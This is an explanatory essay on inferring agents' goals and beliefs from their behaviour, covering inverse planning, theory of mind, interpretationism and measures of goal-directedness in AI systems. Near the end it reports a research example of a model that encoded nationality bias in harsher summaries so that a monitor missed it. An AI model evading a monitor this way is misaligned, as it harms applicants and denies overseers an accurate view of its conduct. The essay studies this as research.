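The number β measures how reliable the agent is. Nora chooses at random if β is 0. Her estimates are 0.63 for the kitchen and 0.27 for the office, so she goes to the kitchen with probability 0.8 if β is about 3.85 and 0.97 if β is 10. An observer who overestimates β will therefore become too confident after a single trip.

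### Recognising goals with a planner

For anything longer than a walk to the next room, it is hard to say how likely the observed actions are under each goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate this with a planner, a program that looks for the cheapest sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each possible goal G, they run the planner twice. One run finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

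P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ).

Suppose an agent can move up, left or right, each at a cost of 1, and its first move is up. Its goal may be straight ahead, ahead to the left or ahead to the right. A shortest path to each goal starts with a move up. Starting sideways would add two moves if the goal is straight ahead, but each of the other goals also has a shortest path that starts sideways. With β = 1, the agent moves up with probability 0.88 if the goal is straight ahead and 0.5 otherwise. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, the goal straight ahead now has probability 0.47 and each of the others 0.27.

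In their larger example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid wanders to E, one of six possible goals labelled A to F. After six steps, its path has added about 3.2 to the cost of reaching A but only 0.8 to the cost of reaching C, so C is more likely than A. The method favours A, B and C until the third step, C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh. The path is not a shortest path to any of the goals, so the researchers' earlier method, which assumed perfectly efficient agents, would have ruled out all six.

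They also tested the method on six sets of problems. In one, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Using a planner that always finds an optimal plan, and seeing only a tenth of the agent's actions, the method always ranked the true word as most likely, but on average six words tied for that rank. With half of the actions, about two words tied. This planner needed at least twenty minutes per problem. A planner that accepts the first plan it finds took under a minute, but with a tenth of the actions, the true word was never among those ranked most likely.

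These programs infer goals from the efficiency of an agent's path, while the behavioural definition uses only the chance of success. On the grid, every move succeeds and the agent can still reach all six goals after any step. Every step is therefore equally good for all six by the behavioural definition, so the path is no evidence of which one the agent wants unless the observer assumes that agents also prefer shorter routes.

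Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent and the observer both know the starting situation, so their method can't represent Nora looking for tea in the wrong room. A planner that works with the agent's probabilities can extend the method to agents that are unsure where things are, but such planners handle only much smaller problems.

### How people infer goals

People seem to infer goals in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien with a goal. They compared the volunteers' judgments with those of several computer models. Most of the models calculated how an approximately rational agent would move towards each goal, then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the movements.

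In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that was easiest to reach through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same movement didn't make them think that goal less likely. Viewers therefore took account of what the dot could have done instead, as the behavioural definition also requires.

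In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched a dot travel to a goal up to four times, sometimes with a detour through the same spot, and predicted which path it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

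| What the model assumes about the goal | Judging during the movement | Judging an earlier point | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is probably whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model, a simple rule of thumb, did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment. It failed mainly where the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For example, when the dot had gone around the wall despite the gap and was now moving in a direction that suited two goals equally, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the two were about equally likely under the rule of thumb.

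No single model did best in all three experiments. The researchers fitted the noise parameter β separately for each experiment, and its best value ranged from 0.5 to 5. The results are good evidence that people reason about goals by assuming approximate rationality, at least in mazes. They don't show that people infer goals correctly, because a dot in an animation has no goals.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

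In the mazes, the dot could see everything, so its beliefs always matched the world. Without this assumption, the observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. In the example of Nora's trip, suppose the observer begins with no idea whether she wants tea or wants to avoid it, or which room she thinks it is in. If she chooses the better room for her purpose with probability 0.8, the observer's credences after seeing her go to the kitchen are as follows.

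| | She thinks the tea is probably in the kitchen | She thinks it is probably in the office |
|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| She wants to avoid tea | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The observer's credence that she wants tea is still 0.5, so the trip provides no evidence about her desire. Watching her make the same trip a hundred times with the same beliefs would not help either, but independent evidence about her beliefs would. If the observer was already 90% confident that she thought the tea was in the kitchen, perhaps after seeing her put it there, the trip raises the credence that she wants tea to 0.74.

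In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) modelled how people infer beliefs and desires jointly. In one scene from this line of research, a hungry person can see a Korean food truck but walks past it to check a second parking lot that is out of view. The walk is evidence about both a desire and a belief, because it makes sense only if the person prefers some other food and thinks a truck selling it might be there. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) also modelled how people infer what the person has seen.

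*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a general formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs from its actions. The probability of a goal together with a sequence of beliefs is proportional to the prior probability of the goal, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action given the goal and the current belief, and by the probability of the new belief given what the agent then sees. The formula sums this product over all the ways the world could have been. It rules out many strange explanations because it ties the agent's beliefs to what the agent has seen. If Nora has just seen the tea in the kitchen, the observer can't explain her trip to the kitchen by supposing that she thinks the tea is in the office.

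An agent's behaviour may not fully reveal its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how this uncertainty limits predictions when the environment changes. An observer who has often seen Nora find tea in her office building may still not know where she would look if the company moved.

### Preferences in a physical system

All these methods start with something the observer already treats as an agent, but *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) does not. Its aim is ethical. Under preference utilitarianism, we should satisfy preferences, so we need to know which things have them. The paper's model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose values change step by step according to a fixed rule. Any arrangement of values in a group of cells is a "structure", and the model does not label any structures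 as agents.

For a structure s that exists at a certain time and a utility function u, Oesterheld uses Bayes' rule:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have chosen the structure s. P(u) is the prior plausibility of the utility function u, and Oesterheld suggests giving more weight to functions that are simpler to describe.

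The formula handles trivial goals without a separate condition. Almost everything increases entropy, a measure of disorder, but we don't usually think that almost everything wants to. Suppose there are 1,000 possible structures, of which 500 increase entropy equally well and only two are good at finding tea. A chooser who wanted entropy would pick any given structure from the 500 with probability 0.002, while one who wanted tea would pick a given tea-finder with probability 0.5. If the chosen structure is in both groups and the two utility functions are equally plausible beforehand, the formula makes tea 250 times as probable as entropy. The behavioural definition needs a separate non-triviality condition for such cases, which gives only a yes-or-no result.

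Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximising u was the goal of an entity that chose this structure". But the second can be true when the first is false. A worm on a hook is a good choice for someone who wants fish, but that is no reason to think the worm wants to be eaten. A defender could reply that other utility functions explain the worm's wriggling better, but whether they do depends on the priors, which Oesterheld acknowledges are subjective.

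He also denies that there is a true utility function for the formula to find, because he thinks only the physical structure exists. If the formula gives one utility function a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, he uses the weighted average of the two as the structure's welfare. In other methods in this field, such a split would represent the observer's ignorance of which function is the true one.

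### Goals and mistakes

Oesterheld assumes approximate rationality, as do the models of people watching mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without this assumption. They represent an agent by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. They suppose the observer already knows the complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. Many pairs of planner and reward function still fit that policy. The table gives five such pairs for Nora.

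| What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes the action most likely to achieve what she wants |
| No tea | She takes the action least likely to achieve what she wants |
| Nothing | She does what she does regardless of what she wants |
| To act exactly as she does at each moment | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid acting exactly as she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

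In fact, every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A program that describes a pair therefore needs only a short addition to describe the policy, and so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
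2. Short additions to a description of the policy produce each of the last three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. Whatever the correct pair is, there is one of about the same complexity in which the agent wants the opposite.

They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. It would have to specify every human bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind.

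The behavioural definition avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance: it assumes that agents maximise the estimated probability of their goals. It therefore allows for no mistakes other than false beliefs. If Nora believes the tea is in the kitchen but absent-mindedly walks to the office, and these are her only options, the definition implies that she wants to avoid tea.

A noise model allows for occasional slips but not regular ones. Suppose Nora wants tea but turns towards the office ten times out of habit. An observer who treats these turns as independent choices between tea and a book, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, will calculate odds of more than a million to one that she wants the book.

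*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a known planner and a standard noise model, an agent's behaviour determines its rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Roughly, an observer could add a bonus for entering the kitchen and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the delay between them, without changing what the agent does. This is less worrying than the problem with mistakes, because it doesn't change which policy would be best for the agent in the same environment.

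### Can simplicity still help?

One reply is that the argument would also rule out much of physics. A physical theory combines laws with starting conditions. One could instead describe an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, or put the whole history into the starting conditions and have laws that do nothing. These theories resemble the odd pairs in the table, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

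The reply also points to a gap in the argument. The reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the pair might be the shortest description of that behaviour if human brains really do work by combining something like goals with something like a planner. The three odd pairs would then be slightly longer, because a program would have to generate the policy and then build them from it. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that this isn't so.

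The reply works less well against the reversed pair, which is only two minus signs longer. A search for the shortest program might leave out the minus signs, but such a small difference can depend on the programming language. In physics, two theories that predict the same events are equally useful for many purposes, but someone who wants to help Nora needs to know whether to bring her tea or take it away.

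Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational or which goals are likely, and that these can't be learned from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, and from this they infer that people must already share such assumptions.

These assumptions can be fairly modest. For example, we might assume only that people get better at reaching their goals with practice. If Nora wanders between the rooms in her first week but always goes straight to the tea by her fourth, this suggests that she wanted tea all along and that her early trips elsewhere were mistakes. The assumption rules out the opposite explanation, that she was trying to avoid tea and got steadily worse at it.

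Armstrong's follow-up, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, shows that a short assumption can pick out a very complicated reward function. If the observer can read the agent's program, a simple rule could search it for one component that assigns values to histories and another that uses those values to choose actions. If the rule can confirm that the agent always chooses this way, it returns the first component as the reward function. No rule can do this for every possible program, and this one would find nothing in a human brain, so Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule designed for people. Either rule would use evidence from inside the agent as well as its behaviour.

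### Interpretationism

So far, the observer has been trying to discover desires that the agent has independently of any interpretation. Interpretationists think instead that for an agent to want something just is for the best interpretation of its behaviour to attribute that desire to it.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in rich detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what we could already predict. Treating Nora as wanting tea lets us predict that she will try the office if the kitchen has none, and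 ask a colleague if the office has none either.

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins without knowing what a speaker believes, wants or means. Since each of these depends on the others, the interpreter must assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world to make any progress. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about someone's attitudes. He compared interpretations that fit all the evidence equally well to temperature readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same facts in different ways.

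The principle of charity explains why nobody seriously considers the reversed pair, in which Nora wants to avoid tea and always picks the worst way to do so. That pair makes her hopelessly irrational when another interpretation makes her sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that we need such an assumption to find out what she wants. An interpretationist goes further and says that the assumption is part of what "want" means, so Nora can't secretly have the reversed desires. Charity also helps us interpret her trip to the kitchen. If the tea is there and she has just seen it, we have no reason to suppose she mistakenly thinks it is in the office.

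Interpretationism explains both beliefs and desires, whereas the behavioural definition takes beliefs as given. But interpretationism relies on what makes sense overall, so it gives no simple test for any particular desire. Once the beliefs and options are fixed, the behavioural definition gives a definite answer that anyone can calculate.

Some people object that interpretation depends too much on the interpreter. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accepts that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent. Dennett's view is less relative than this may sound, because the observer does not decide how well the strategy predicts something. However, the best interpretation may depend on its purpose. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that Dennett's stance aims at prediction, whereas someone trying to satisfy people's preferences wants to know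 what those preferences are. Even if we can best predict a smoker by supposing that he wants cigarettes, it may still be a mistake to conclude that supplying them would help him.

Another objection is that successful prediction needs an explanation. In the discussion of jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah asks why something that has so far behaved as if it had goals should continue to do so in completely new situations. jbkjr replies that we can require the interpretation to work in those situations too, but agrees that we need to know something about the internal causes to expect that it will. For example, someone who has watched the delivery robot that follows a fixed table for a year might predict its behaviour well by interpreting it as wanting tea, but that interpretation would fail if builders changed the corridor and the robot locked itself out.

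### What one agent believes about another

An observer's own knowledge can make it harder to interpret someone else's actions. Suppose Nora leaves the tea in the kitchen and goes out. While she is away, Omar sees a colleague move it to the office. The book has been in the office all along, as everyone knows. Nora comes back and walks to the kitchen, and Omar wonders whether she wants the tea or the book.

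If Omar assumes that she knows what he knows, the trip makes no sense for either goal, and he learns nothing from it. He first needs to estimate what she believes. For each belief b that she might have, he multiplies the probability that she has it by the probability that she would go to the kitchen if she had it and wanted G:

P(kitchen | G) = Σ P(b) × P(kitchen | b, G), summed over every belief b.

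As before, she chooses the better room for her goal with probability 0.8. If the office is the better room whichever goal she has, she goes to the kitchen only by mistake, with probability 0.2.

| What Omar thinks about Nora's belief | Chance of this trip if she wants tea | Chance of this trip if she wants the book | His credence that she wants tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the tea has moved | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
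| She thinks it is still in the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| She probably (0.9) thinks it is still in the kitchen | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.79 |

Her trip is bound to fail, but in this case that is no evidence against her wanting tea. *Who Knows What* (2026) says more generally that joint inference is especially relevant when an agent acts rationally on a false belief.

Psychologists use similar stories to test children. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 experiment, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard, his mother moves it while he is out, and children have to say where he will look for it. The children know what he wants and have to predict his action from his false belief, whereas Omar has to infer the desire from the action. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) notes that the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires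 emerges early in childhood, possibly in infancy. Researchers have also tried tests of this kind on language models.

Programs that recognise plans can also represent such cases. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes agents' beliefs in epistemic logic and uses planners that can reason about those beliefs. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith) considers agents who have false beliefs about whether a plan will work. Once Omar works out that Nora wants tea and that her plan will fail, he can tell her where the tea is.

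Sometimes an agent's choice depends on what she believes about another person's mind. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a woman who wants to meet a man called Ali. He tends to choose good bars near his office, but she doesn't know where he works. After running into him at one bar, she infers that his office is probably nearby, and the next day she picks a bar in the same area. If that bar is mediocre and there are better ones elsewhere, an observer might conclude that she has poor taste. To see that she wants to meet Ali, the observer has to work out what she inferred about him from his choice of bar.

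Agents who know that someone is watching can mislead the observer about what they want. If Nora wants to hide her tea drinking from Omar, she might go to the office first and pick up the book. This will mislead Omar if he assumes that she chose the room only for what she could get there. If he suspects that she is trying to mislead him, the trip is weaker evidence that she wants the book, and he has to estimate what she thinks he will conclude from it.

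## Measuring the goals of artificial agents

Unlike Omar when he watches Nora, someone studying an artificial agent can design its surroundings, put it in the same situation hundreds of times and sometimes read its internal state. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did all three with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

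### A language model in a maze

The model received a square grid as text, showing the walls, its position and a goal square, and it moved one square at a time. An attempt failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The grids came in five sizes and six densities of walls. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination, ran the model ten times on each grid, and used a search algorithm to find the optimal moves.

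The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). All its moves were optimal when there were no walls, but only 67% were in the densest mazes. The researchers also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, but an agent that favoured particular directions might do better on one version than on another. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

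Other grids contained a key. In some of these, the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, and in the rest the key was useless.

| Grid | Attempts that reached the goal | Attempts that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
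| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

When there was no door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Where the two routes were equally short, checking only whether the agent maximises its chance of reaching the goal would not reveal any attraction to the key, because both routes meet that criterion.

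### Lack of ability or lack of desire?

An agent can fail to reach a goal because it doesn't have that goal or because it lacks the ability. A beginner who loses every game of chess may badly want to win. The behavioural definition allows for no mistakes other than false beliefs, so an agent that knows where all the walls in a maze are but can't work out the way through may count as not desiring the goal.

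One solution, which Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to measure ability separately. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Everitt's team first tests the skills that a task requires, then calculates how well the agent would do if it used them fully, and compares this with how well it actually does. Suppose a robot can find the right room 80% of the time and, once there, can make tea 90% of the time. If it used both skills fully, it would make tea 72% of the time. If it succeeds 70% of the time, nearly all its failures are due to limited skill. If it succeeds only 36% of the time, it is using half of its ability.

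According to Arghal and colleagues, this work showed that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance. However, the method assumes that the agent tries its best in the tests of skill. A robot with no interest in tea might make little effort in those tests too, so its lack of interest would look like a lack of skill.

Arghal and colleagues instead looked for the model's beliefs. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. The better of two kinds of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It often blurred the positions of the agent and the goal, but its best guesses of those positions were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

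The researchers then worked out which moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed map had been right, which is how the behavioural definition would assess them. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this map.

However, the map may not accurately show what the model believed. Overall, the model's moves usually fitted the real grid better than the map. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid, so even a map with the goal in the wrong place would make some mistakes look sensible by chance. The researchers also tried altering the model's internal activity, but this changed its moves only when they altered every layer of the network at once, so they have not yet established that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

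Researchers had some success in reading the model's plans with probes. After the model had reasoned about the grid, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, up from 42% before. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### Do a model's decisions fit one set of beliefs?

The behavioural definition takes an agent's beliefs as given, so it can't apply to a language model that has nothing like beliefs. For example, a model might describe a patient as probably ill, but turn down a good bet that the patient is ill when someone words the question differently. If its answers varied like this all the time, there would be no estimated probability for its choices to maximise.

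Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

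For each case, they asked the model for three judgments of probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Most decisions came with stated payoffs. For instance, a bet might gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, this bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above one third. In other prompts, they told the model to act if the probability was above one third, or said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three versions should lead to the same decision.

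The researchers estimated the hidden number z for each case from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For each kind of decision, they assumed that

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β stay the same for every case and β is positive. A higher degree of belief therefore always makes the model more likely to say yes.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three areas and applied it to the third, and when they did the same with the three ways of stating the payoffs. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They were also often more reluctant to act when a prompt described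 the decision as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

Asking a model directly for a probability also worked well. For the best models, this single answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full estimate.

A model's probability estimates can change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. To infer a model's goal from one of its choices, we should therefore use its probability estimates from the same conversation, since it may reach a different conclusion in another.

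These results are encouraging for applying the behavioural definition to capable models, at least for single decisions about yes-or-no questions. But they concern only beliefs. The prompts specified which mistakes to avoid, so the experiment does not show what the models would pursue without those instructions.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use prediction to measure how strongly an agent pursues a given goal. An agent is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by supposing that it is optimising that function. Their score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In outline, it works as follows:

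1. Choose a utility function, for example one that gives a mouse 1 for reaching some cheese and 0 otherwise.
2. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from choosing at random to always choosing the best action.
3. Pick the policy from this range that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Measure how much better it predicts the mouse's actions than the assumption that all actions are equally likely.

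Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and has to turn left or right once. If it turns towards the cheese nine times in ten, the best policy in the range also does so with probability 0.9. Using logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1, and one that turns at random scores 0. With more than two options, the maximum score is higher, because a random choice is less likely to be right.

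Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the MEG score. The score is also 0 for any outcome the agent can't influence, so MEG does not need a separate condition to exclude trivial goals such as the sunrise. MEG differs from the intention quotient, which compares an agent's chance of success with the best and worst it could have achieved.

Without a restriction on the utility function, every agent would count as fully goal-directed, since its behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher define utility over states of the world rather than the agent's actions. They have tested the method only in small experiments with Markov decision processes.

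### Does the score measure a property of the agent?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that scores like this measure how well a formal model fits the agent, rather than an objective property of the agent, and that someone has to choose the model.

Some of their examples show what the score can't detect. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random may behave the same way. Both score 0, but no mouse could score higher in that maze, so the score doesn't show that either mouse lacks the goal. This is a fair point, but a researcher can easily deal with it by testing the mice in a maze with cheese.

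A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also want cheese with olives but not cheese alone. Each description gives a different utility function, and several may predict the mouse's behaviour equally well.

Goals are even harder to measure when there are several agents. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To work out the best move, the first mouse has to reason about the second, which may be reasoning about the first. MEG treats the rest of the world as following fixed probabilities, so it leaves this reasoning out. Methods that include it soon require too much computation.

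A measurement can depend on a framework without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen the road, the speed is a fact about the car. Similarly, once a researcher has specified the utility function, the available actions and what the agent can observe, the agent's behaviour determines its score. Experiments can also distinguish many rival descriptions of an agent's goal. To find out whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, we can swap that piece for another. If no experiment could distinguish two descriptions, it may not matter much which one we use.

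Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. The reply also leaves a problem for anyone worried that an AI system has an unexpected goal, because MEG can measure how well a proposed goal predicts the system's behaviour, but somebody has to think of that goal first, or at least of a family of utility functions that includes it.

Looking inside the system might help, and MacDermott and colleagues hope to define utility functions over a network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the system contains goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that another program could not identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is limited evidence, because the program used only the weights. The probes in the maze experiment used a network's activity while it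 was working and recovered the approximate position of the goal.

### Desires proposed by an observer

If people have to propose the goals, they can at least check how much of an agent's behaviour these goals explain. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues describe a way to do this without access to the agent's program or rewards in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024). They watch the agent, describe each situation with a short list of facts, and record how often each action and each new situation follows it. These frequencies form a policy graph.

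An observer then proposes some desires. Each desire consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil it in those situations. For example, an agent in a cooking game fulfils the desire to serve soup if it is holding soup in front of the serving counter and puts the soup down there. A program uses the policy graph to calculate the probability that an agent in a given situation will go on to fulfil the desire. If this probability is above a chosen threshold, the method attributes an intention to the agent.

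The researchers tested this on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make onion soup together. They proposed three kinds of desire: to start filling a pot, to continue filling it and to serve the soup. For each agent, they built policy graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent with the best result had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled its intentions with a probability of 91%. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game.

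The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it averages the graph's own probabilities only over situations in which they are above 0.5, and so could not have been lower than 50%. An agent that acted at random also got a high figure, because even random actions usually led to success from a few situations. But the agent was in such situations less than 0.1% of the time in one of the kitchens, so the two figures together show that the proposed desires don't explain its behaviour.

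The behavioural definition would treat these situations differently because it compares the agent's action with the alternatives. If an agent is likely to succeed whatever it does, its success is not evidence of what it wants.

The policy graphs can also fail to show a desire that an agent is unable to act on. In one game, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. The researchers found that it was stuck because its partner was not passing it a plate, so it may have wanted to serve soup the whole time.

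### When both beliefs and goals are unknown

In a cooking game, an observer can easily guess what a well-trained agent is supposed to want. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is harder with language models. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We usually have a good idea of what animals want, such as food, safety or a mate, so we can infer their beliefs from what they do. But we may know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model.

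We could say that a language model wants to reduce its errors in training. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that an animal wants to spread its genes. The spread of genes may explain how the animal came to have its desires, but the animal doesn't think about its genes when it looks for food.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example of how much easier it is to infer beliefs when the goal is known. An agent wants to cure a patient and has to choose between two treatments. Which one works better depends on a hidden condition, and the agent knows how likely the patient is to have it. Suppose the agent thinks that treatment A cures 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it, while treatment B cures 60% of all patients. If α is the probability that the patient has the condition, A is better when

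0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) > 0.6,

which means when α is above two thirds. An observer who varies α and sees the agent switch at two thirds learns something about its estimates, because they must make the two treatments equally good at that point. With enough experiments of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the agent's beliefs about causes and effects. This is a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which applies to agents that choose well in a wide range of altered environments.

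The method fails if the observer does not know the goal. An agent that wanted to keep patients ill would make the same choices if it thought that treatment A cures 20% of patients with the condition and 80% of those without it, and that treatment B cures 40% of all patients. Levine notes that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goal and its beliefs, as the argument from irrational agents also implies.

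Language models are difficult to experiment on for other reasons too. To test whether a person wants something, we can ask what they would do if their beliefs were different. We can try to change a language model's beliefs by changing the prompt, but Smith and colleagues point out that it may respond by playing a role. A person's conduct can also reveal what they really think when it conflicts with what they say. In ordinary conversation, a model acts only by producing text, so if it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write code or use other tools may be easier to study.

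A model may not have been aiming at what its behaviour achieves, even when we can see the effect. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been trying to hide information about nationality, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities.

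If critical language was the best available way of getting past the monitor, the one-choice version of the behavioural definition attributes a desire to do so even to a model that writes that way only out of habit. The counterfactual version can distinguish desire from habit by considering what the model would do if it came to believe that the monitor also penalised critical language. A model that wanted to hide the information from the monitor would look for another way to pass it on, while a model with only a habit would go on writing as before.

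### Do language models have desires?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on most theories of desire, some AI systems already have desires. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Their main example is a 2023 simulation of a small town called Smallville. Each resident has a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and a memory that records what it observes. A language model uses the resident's goals and most relevant memories to plan its day.

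One resident's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this behaviour is part of the kind of disposition that counts as a desire on Stalnaker's theory. Interpretationists should also agree that the resident wanted to hold a party, because otherwise it is hard to explain what its many conversations had in common.

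In Smallville, an engineer can find an agent's desire to hold a party written as a sentence in a file. But the sentence counts as a desire only because the program uses it to make plans. If the program ignored it, the agent would still have the sentence in its memory but would have no disposition to hold a party.

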